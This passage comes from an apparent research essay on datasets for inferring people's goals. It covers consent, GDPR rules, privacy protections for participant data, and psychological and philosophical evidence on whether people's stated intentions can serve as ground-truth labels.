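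Children need further protection. Many of the reflections students wrote while playing Crystal Island are probably harmless, but some could show that a student has trouble reading or didn't understand the lesson, and she may not want them online when she applies for a job. In the United States, the rules for federally funded research generally require both a parent's permission and the child's own agreement. But a child may find it hard to refuse in a classroom, so it helps if students can play the same game without being part of the study.

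Bystanders usually can't give consent. A research car can't stop to ask every pedestrian for permission, so most of the people in PIE probably don't know they are in it. Blurring their faces would protect them, but it would also hide where they are looking, which is some of the best evidence of whether they mean to cross. Recordings of screens and emails also include bystanders, such as friends who wrote to a participant, and the participant's consent doesn't cover them.

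### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Under Article 3, it also covers organizations outside the EU that monitor the behavior of people there, so an American university that records volunteers' screens in Madrid has to comply. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, so researchers should check the version in force.

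The regulation protects information about any identifiable person. Replacing names with numbers, as AOL did, does not take data outside its scope. Under Recital 26, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Data that seemed anonymous when an expert needed several days to identify someone may therefore count as personal data once identification costs 50 cents.

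Article 5 of the GDPR requires organizations to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it later in ways that conflict with them. Scientific research does not count as a conflicting use if the researchers apply safeguards such as replacing names with codes. Researchers also need a legal basis under Article 6. Consent is one of six such bases, and a public university may be able to rely on its public task instead. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, though Recital 33 allows people to consent to an area of research when the exact purposes aren't yet clear.

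Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of "special categories" of data, with exceptions that include explicit consent and research that EU or national law permits with suitable safeguards. These categories are data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; data about health, sex life or sexual orientation; genetic data; and biometric data used to identify someone. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the protections also apply to data that reveal such facts indirectly. The case concerned officials' declarations, published online, that named their partners, from which readers could infer sexual orientation. Goal inference can easily produce this kind of data, for example by revealing from someone's searches that they are looking for a cancer specialist. Article 9 doesn't list debts or plans to leave a job, but the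 GDPR's ordinary rules still protect them.

Article 7 of the GDPR lets people withdraw their consent at any time and requires that this be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier use of the data unlawful. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, except where erasure would seriously impair the research. An organization that must erase data it has published also has to take reasonable steps to tell others using the data about the request. If thousands of people have downloaded a dataset, these steps won't reach all of them. Researchers can make withdrawal more meaningful by giving participants a few weeks to review their records before publication.

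When an online service relies on consent, Article 8 of the regulation also requires a parent's authorization for children under 16. Member states may lower that age to 13.

### What protection costs

Wang and colleagues set up OPeRA's plugin to skip login, account and checkout pages. A script then masked user names, zip codes, addresses, workplaces and payment details before anyone saw the data, and the researchers checked the result by hand. The main drawback was that they had to infer purchases from clicks.

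Masking does little to hide participants from readers who already know them. OPeRA recruited through personal contacts, and its dataset describes each shopper's background and personality. Six age groups, two genders and five levels of education would make 60 combinations. If the 51 shoppers were equally likely to have any of these, about 22 would have a combination that no one else shared. Real samples are less evenly spread, so the number would be lower, but a friend would need only a few details to recognize someone. Publishing broader categories would reduce this risk but leave less information for studying how goals differ between people.

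Free text is harder to protect. To measure how well different changes protect it, Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people, so the correct identities were known. They then tested 12 AI configurations on 143 interviews that at least one of the configurations had already identified.

| Change to the interview | Share of characters changed | Average identification rate |
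|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names and similar details masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Names masked and text paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Revealing phrases removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Personal details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Even with names masked, at least one configuration identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. These rates don't apply to ordinary participants, because the people in the test had introduced themselves publicly online and all 143 interviews had already proved identifiable. But the rates are still useful for comparing the four methods, and masking names, the usual practice, gave the weakest protection.

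Replacing details with false ones worked best but also does the most damage to a test of value inference. If an editor changes the sick father in Lisbon to a business partner, the record gives a different reason for the woman's hurry, and a method that correctly infers a family emergency from the other details will be marked wrong. Removing revealing phrases is safer for the labels, although the phrase that identifies a person may also explain what she wanted.

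Tempo filters material before the system uses it. A program on the participant's computer first deletes screenshots that contain items such as credit card numbers. A second filter then uses the participant's past behavior to estimate what she would expect to share. For example, it would block a bank's login page if the system had never observed her sharing financial information. This filter suits people's differing ideas of privacy better than a fixed list, but it has to learn about a person before it can protect her. Like participants' own deletions, it probably removes goals related to money or health more often than goals related to work. Sapkota and colleagues did not measure what their filters removed, so the size of this bias is unknown.

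Researchers can also collect less data. *SearchLog* (2026) presents a browser extension that records only sessions that someone deliberately starts, and advises researchers to avoid personal accounts and highly private tasks. The resulting data is safer to share, but researchers can't use it to test whether a method works on goals people prefer to keep private.

Controlled access means the data can stay detailed, because fewer people have it. Wen and Li don't release their synthetic interviews, which still describe real people. They are designing a service that would let other researchers run tests under supervision. With such a service, outsiders may be unable to check the labels, and their work stops if the owners close it. Releasing nothing is safest for participants, but later researchers then have to record new people, as they do with Tempo.

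When researchers assign the tasks, masking personal details is usually enough to allow a public release, because the goals were never the participants' own. Controlled access is the better compromise when people explain their real decisions, since those explanations also serve as the goal labels and masking them could make the labels less useful.

### Questions to ask before using a dataset

1. What did participants agree to? A statement that they "consented" isn't enough. The consent form, or at least its wording on publication and reuse, should be available from the makers.
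2. Does the planned test infer anything that participants weren't told about, such as health or religion? If so, it needs a new ethics review and possibly new consent.
3. Do the records include people who never agreed, such as passers-by, relatives or the senders of emails?
4. Were any participants children, and did both they and their parents agree?
5. Could a colleague or relative recognize a participant from what remains after masking?
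6. What did the makers remove to protect privacy, and which goals are missing as a result?
7. Has anyone withdrawn since the first release? Testers should use the latest version and delete older copies.
8. Where will the test send the data? If the model runs on a company's servers, the company's terms should rule out training on the records and limit how long it keeps them.
9. Would assigned tasks or a less personal dataset answer the same question?

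## Whether a stated intention counts as ground truth

A Crystal Island student picks "Explore Island" from a list of goals, a Diplomacy player marks a message as a lie, and an Amazon shopper types a reason for a click. If researchers treat such statements as ground truth, any method that disagrees with them is wrong. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. People know what they intend.
2. They report it sincerely.
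3. The report describes the goal that produced the recorded behavior.
4. It does so at the level of detail that the test requires.

A method that contradicts a statement is certainly wrong only if all four premises are true of that statement. Even if each premise held for 90% of the statements in a dataset, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 66% (0.9⁴).

### Do people know what they intend?

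A woman walking to the post office knows where she is going without watching which way she turns. In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) calls this knowledge of one's own actions "non-observational." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also means that people don't infer it from evidence. A stranger walking behind the woman has only her route to go on. If Anscombe is right, the woman's statement is a different kind of evidence from the stranger's guess, even when the two agree.

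The encyclopedia describes a well-known objection to Anscombe by the philosopher Donald Davidson. A man presses hard as he writes, to make ten carbon copies. He may be making all ten intentionally without knowing it, because he can't tell whether the last sheets are legible. Anscombe's defenders reply that he knows he is engaged in making ten copies, even if he has to go over the page again. The dispute matters little for goal labels, which record what a person is trying to do, because on either view the man knows he is trying to make ten copies.

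Nisbett and Wilson (1977) raise a more serious challenge in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, arguing that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their studies, 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

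In another study, students memorized pairs of words and later named the first example that came to mind in various categories. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students rarely mentioned the word pairs when they explained their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

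Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own behavior much as an onlooker would, by choosing a cause that sounds plausible. They therefore count a report as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given a general description of the situation. In a study of how various facts about a person influenced ratings of her, participants' reports failed this test. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalyzed that study in 1978 and found that participants did have some access to what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life.

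Even if Nisbett and Wilson are right about causes, people may still know their goals. Someone who chose the rightmost stockings knew she was trying to pick the best pair, but was wrong about what had influenced her choice. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know more about their own plans than observers do. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds that skeptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and fault introspection for not revealing the causes.

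The distinction between stating a goal and explaining a choice helps testers decide which labels to trust. In OPeRA, the question "What are you looking for?" elicits a goal, while "Why did you click on this product?" can elicit a theory about what caused the click. To measure the difference, testers can assign people a task and ask them an hour later what they had been trying to do and why they had made particular choices. They would then apply Nisbett and Wilson's standard by checking whether the answers were more accurate than an onlooker's.

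The accuracy of a stated intention also depends on when the person is asked. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are currently attending to, and often what they attended to a few seconds ago. Their reports are inaccurate when the question comes much later or concerns something they never noticed, such as the position of a pair of stockings. Nisbett and Wilson agree that delay makes reports less accurate, and expect explanations to become more stereotyped as memories fade. People usually have their current goal in mind because they need it to choose their next step, so asking during the task is most likely to get a correct answer.

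### Choices that people never made

*Choice blindness* is a failure to notice that the outcome of a choice differs from what one chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

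Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting people who voiced a suspicion afterwards raised the share to at most 26%. Participants noticed no more swaps when the two faces looked very different, though they noticed somewhat more when they had unlimited time to choose.

The rest explained choices they had not made. Their explanations were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde woman. Others described the face originally chosen. For example, one participant praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn face. Most explanations were too general to fit one face better than the other.

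These results cast more doubt on stated goals than the stocking study does, because participants were wrong about what they had chosen as well as why. Anyone relying only on their explanations would have concluded that some of them preferred the face they had rejected. They presumably still knew that their task was to pick the more attractive face. The experiment is therefore a reason to distrust reported preferences between particular options, especially when the options are unfamiliar and nothing is at stake. It is much weaker evidence against a report such as "I'm looking for a kettle".

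Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with 30 students and changed how they asked about one of the three swapped choices. They laid the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes. The interviewer asked the student to think back to the moment when the faces appeared and describe what happened next, what he looked at first and how he knew he had decided, but she never asked why he made the choice. After these interviews, students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%), compared with 16 of 48 (33%) after the usual question.

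The interviewers knew which photographs they had swapped, and both figures include students who recognized the swap only after learning about the trick. Immediate detections alone rose from 10% to 32%, which still suggests that people often remember more about a choice than they say when briefly asked why. But the method is too slow for most datasets. Even at 17 minutes each, interviews for OPeRA's 604 rationales would have taken 171 hours.

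### Do they say what they know?

Some participants in these experiments may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between color photographs on a computer, which then displayed the wrong picture eight times. Participants reported 56% of these swaps while explaining their choices. After the researchers revealed the manipulation and showed them all the pairs, participants identified 84% of the swapped pairs and wrongly picked only about 3% of the others.

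A participant might have worked out only at that point which pictures didn't match her choices, and not noticed during the experiment. But an eye tracker also recorded people's pupils widening when a swapped picture appeared, even when they said nothing about it. Of the ten participants who never reported a swap, nine thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen.

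These people knew what they had chosen, which supports the first premise, but they gave reasons for a choice they knew they hadn't made. They thought the researchers wanted an explanation of the picture, and they weren't trying to deceive anyone. CaSiNo's players similarly came up with reasons for priorities they had been assigned at random.

Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, doubt that reluctance to speak up explains choice blindness. They gave 80 people an easy way to object, a button labeled "I actually prefer the other face". Participants still accepted 77% of the swapped faces. Vogel and colleagues also cite several studies that found no link between choice blindness and a wish to make a good impression. Grassi and colleagues conclude that the effect depends strongly on how easy the options are to tell apart, which may explain part of the disagreement.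 Some people probably miss the swap while others notice it but don't say so, and a written rationale doesn't show which happened.

*Social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, is easier to predict. In 1993 Kirk Hadaway and colleagues counted people in American churches and estimated that attendance was about half what people reported in surveys. People probably also overstate goals such as thrift, health and concern for others.

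This can make a good method look unreliable when it correctly identifies goals that people don't admit to. Suppose that 20 of 100 people who buy an expensive kettle want to impress their guests, but ten of those 20 say they wanted "quality". A method that identifies every goal correctly will score 90% against these labels. But of the 20 times it answers "to impress guests", ten will contradict the labels, so the tester may conclude that the method is too cynical.

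People also misjudge what they would do when nothing depends on their answer, which economists call *hypothetical bias*. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they did pay. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, so someone who would pay $20 for a kettle might say $27. A few studies with very large gaps raised the average ratio to 2.6. The bias applies mainly to hypothetical questions, so researchers can avoid much of it by asking people about a purchase they are making now.

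Researchers can also give participants a reason to describe their goals accurately. For example, they could offer to buy a participant whatever kettle best fits her description. If she says "the cheapest" but wants a well-made one, she will get a kettle she doesn't like. This works only for goals that the researchers can fulfill and that the participant isn't too embarrassed to have anyone fulfill.

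### Did the stated goal produce the behavior?

People often fail to do what they sincerely intend. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments in 2006 in which researchers had strengthened people's intentions. The intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behavior changed by only 0.36. Ryan Rhodes and Gert-Jan de Bruijn combined studies of physical activity in 2013 and divided the participants into four groups:

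| | Was active | Was not active |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to be | 42% | 36% |
| Did not intend to be | 2% | 21% |

The figures add up to 101% because of rounding. Of those who intended to be active, 46% were not. A method that sees only behavior will be right about 95% of the time if it infers from a person's exercise that she intended to exercise, but wrong 63% of the time if it infers from inactivity that she had no such intention. Some of the 36% who reported an intention but were inactive may have overstated it to please the researchers, but probably not all of them.

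People who fail to do what they intended still had the intention. Anscombe notes that "I am going to do it" can turn out false because the speaker was lying or because she didn't do it. Only a lie makes the sentence a bad goal label. Anscombe compares a man who shops from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the detective's list, the detective's record is wrong, but if it doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what the shopper did. In a passage that the encyclopedia quotes, she calls this a mistake "of performance".

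When behavior doesn't match a stated goal, the mistake is in the behavior, as when a shopper buys something other than what is on their list. An observer's label is more like a detective's record of what the shopper bought, so a mismatch means the label is wrong. A researcher who corrects a stated goal to fit the behavior, as Deng and colleagues did with some of Mind2Web's descriptions, is therefore treating the goal as an observer's label.

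Abandoned goals need different treatment. If someone writes on Monday that she will buy the cheapest kettle and shops on Thursday, she may have changed her mind in between. If so, her statement is a correct label for her goal on Monday but not for her clicks on Thursday. Researchers should therefore record when each goal was stated and ask again close to the action. Many people who fail to exercise as they intended may have given up the goal, but a survey that asks only once, at the start, can't distinguish them from people who kept the goal and never found the time.

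A statement made after the action has the opposite weakness, because the person may infer her goal from what happened. In another part of the experiment by Vogel and colleagues, the computer forced the cursor toward the face the participant didn't want, then displayed the face she did want. Participants rejected the face they had wanted in 59% of these trials, and were very confident in doing so. When they later chose again between the same two faces, they were about 2.6 times less likely to pick their original favorite. They seem to have inferred a preference from the cursor's movement and then adopted it. A shopper who is asked what she wanted after an unintended click could do the same.

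### How detailed is the goal?

A shopper may know that she wants a kettle but not exactly what a quieter one is worth to her. According to the theory of *constructed preferences*, people often work out such answers when asked, using whatever the situation suggests. In an experiment that Dan Ariely and colleagues published in 2003, the fifth of students whose social security numbers had the highest last two digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. The amounts depended heavily on an irrelevant number, but nearly everyone still bid more for the keyboard than for a less valuable trackball.

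If the theory is right, a label such as "wants a keyboard more than a trackball" may be sound while "would pay $56" is an artifact of the question. Much of the evidence comes from *preference reversals*, in which people choose a safe bet over a risky one but put a higher price on the risky one. The two answers can't both reflect one fixed ranking, so many psychologists have concluded that people have no such ranking until someone asks.

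O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that this conclusion doesn't follow. They compare choices with valuations, in which people name the amount that would make two options equally good. For example, a person might choose between a guaranteed $14 and a 50% chance of $30. She could instead be asked what guaranteed sum would be as good as the gamble, and any answer below $14 would imply that she prefers the guaranteed $14.

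Suppose the gamble is worth $13 to her, but her judgment of it varies each time she considers it. If her judgments follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1 when she chooses, she will take the certain $14 about 84% of the time. If naming a price is harder and the standard deviation is $4, she will name a sum below $14 only about 60% of the time. The two methods differ by 24 percentage points even though her preference never changes. A stable preference requires only that both figures for the same person fall on the same side of 50%.

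O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to 323 earlier experiments. Even with their strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the experiments had results statistically incompatible with stable preferences. In a second collection of 424 experiments, the share was 12%.

But these tests are weak, because many combinations of answers are compatible with stable preferences. The second collection also records choices and valuations from the same people, which allows a stronger test. That test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The rejections could mean that the preferences were unstable or that the noise doesn't follow the bell curves the test assumes. The deviations had no consistent direction, with choices more cautious than valuations in about half of the groups and less cautious in the rest.

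A tester therefore can't conclude from two conflicting answers that the person had no preference, or assume that one exact preference lies behind them. Repeating each question several times helps separate the two possibilities, because random variation averages out but an effect of the wording does not. All these experiments used gambles, so the percentages don't carry over to goals such as finding a file or booking a flight, which people can usually state without naming an amount.

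### Three positions and how each would score a method

Some people hold that a person's statement settles what they intended. This is close to how we treat one another in daily life, where we don't usually tell a colleague who says he is going out for coffee that he is mistaken about his own purpose. The position can allow for lies and slips of the tongue, but it otherwise treats the statement as final. Scoring is therefore simple, since an answer is right only if it matches the statement.

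But we sometimes overrule what people say about their own intentions. Anscombe herself asks whether a man can determine his intentions just by saying what they are. In her example of the poisoned cistern, the man says he was only doing his job. If he had also checked that the family was at home before he started, few people would accept his account.

On the second position, the statement is *fallible evidence* of a fact about what the person was trying to do. She usually knows that fact better than anyone else, but she can be wrong or insincere. A tester therefore has to estimate how often statements of a given kind are wrong. One way is to assign goals to some participants and later ask them what they were trying to do. The tester can then give each inferred goal partial credit in proportion to its probability, or correct the overall score for the expected share of wrong labels. This position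 fits the experimental evidence best, but the error rate measured with assigned goals may underestimate the rate for embarrassing or private goals.

The third position is that there is no definite fact about a person's intention before someone asks. Johansson (2006), in *Choice Blindness*, draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that beliefs, desires and intentions are tools people use to predict and make sense of themselves and others, not entities in the brain. On this view, a shopper who explains her click is interpreting her behavior, perhaps for the first time. The Tempo participant who said "I don't really know what the goal is myself" may have been describing what is normally the case.

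A tester who accepts this can still check whether a method predicts what people will say or do, but should not describe the result as accuracy in inferring their goals. The tester can treat a person's answer as settled for practical purposes if it stays the same however researchers ask the question, but if it changes with how they ask, no inference about that answer can be right or wrong.

The third position is unlikely to hold in every case. Someone who writes "kettle" on a list, drives to a store and asks for the kettles had a goal before any researcher asked about it. Johansson and colleagues say that people can form very specific intentions in advance, and warn only against assuming that they always do. The position is most plausible for fine comparisons people have never had to make and values they have never had to put into words. In these cases, conflicts between choices and written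 reasons, as in the Dutch energy survey, may have no correct resolution.

### The shopper who said "cheapest"

Before a shopper looks for a kettle online, a pop-up asks for her goal. She types "the cheapest kettle". The store has one for $24 with poor reviews, one for $27 with good reviews, and many others for up to $120. She buys the one for $27. Three methods that infer her goal from her clicks and purchase, without her statement, each give a different answer.

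| Method's answer | The statement settles it | The statement is fallible evidence | No definite fact before asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest kettle | Right | 0.75 | Not scored |
| A cheap kettle with good reviews | Wrong | 0.25 | Not scored |
| A low-priced kettle | Partly right | Partly right | Right |

If her stated intention counts as ground truth, her goal was to buy the cheapest kettle, regardless of which one she bought. The third answer is a partial match because it leaves out that she wanted the lowest price. She may have overlooked the $24 kettle, in which case her purchase was a mistake in carrying out that goal.

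The shopper may also have changed her mind, and the researchers can check this with a test from Anscombe. A person who does one thing to achieve another can't calmly accept that the first won't lead to the second. The researchers tell the shopper that a cheaper kettle was available. If she wants to exchange hers, she still wanted the cheapest when she bought it. If she says she saw the cheaper one and didn't trust it, her new statement settles what she wanted when she bought, and the session needs two labels, one for the start and one for the purchase.

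If the statement is fallible evidence, the tester has to consider how people use the word "cheapest". Suppose that 90% of shoppers who want the lowest price say "the cheapest", and so do 30% of those who want a cheap kettle with good reviews, because they are speaking loosely. If the two goals are equally common, the probability that she wanted the lowest price is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75,

which gives the credits in the table. It is tempting to include the purchase as well. Suppose that 10% of shoppers who want the lowest price would end up with the $27 kettle, compared with 40% of those who care about reviews. The probability then falls to

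(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.43,

and the second answer becomes the better one. This may be the best estimate of what she wanted, but it makes a poor label. The 10% and 40% are assumptions about how goals lead to purchases, so the label would favor any method that shares them. A tester should use the purchase only to decide which statements to check against evidence from outside the session.

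If there was no definite fact, "cheapest" was a quick way of saying she didn't want to spend much. She had not yet considered whether she would accept poor reviews to save $3, and the question had no answer until she saw the two kettles side by side. The first two methods disagree on this point, so the tester scores neither on it. To find out how much of her goal was definite, the researchers would have to question other shoppers before they see any products, asking some to describe their goal freely, some to rank price against reviews, and some to say whether they would take a badly reviewed kettle to save $3. If the answers to all three questions agree for most shoppers, the tester can score the first two methods on this point.
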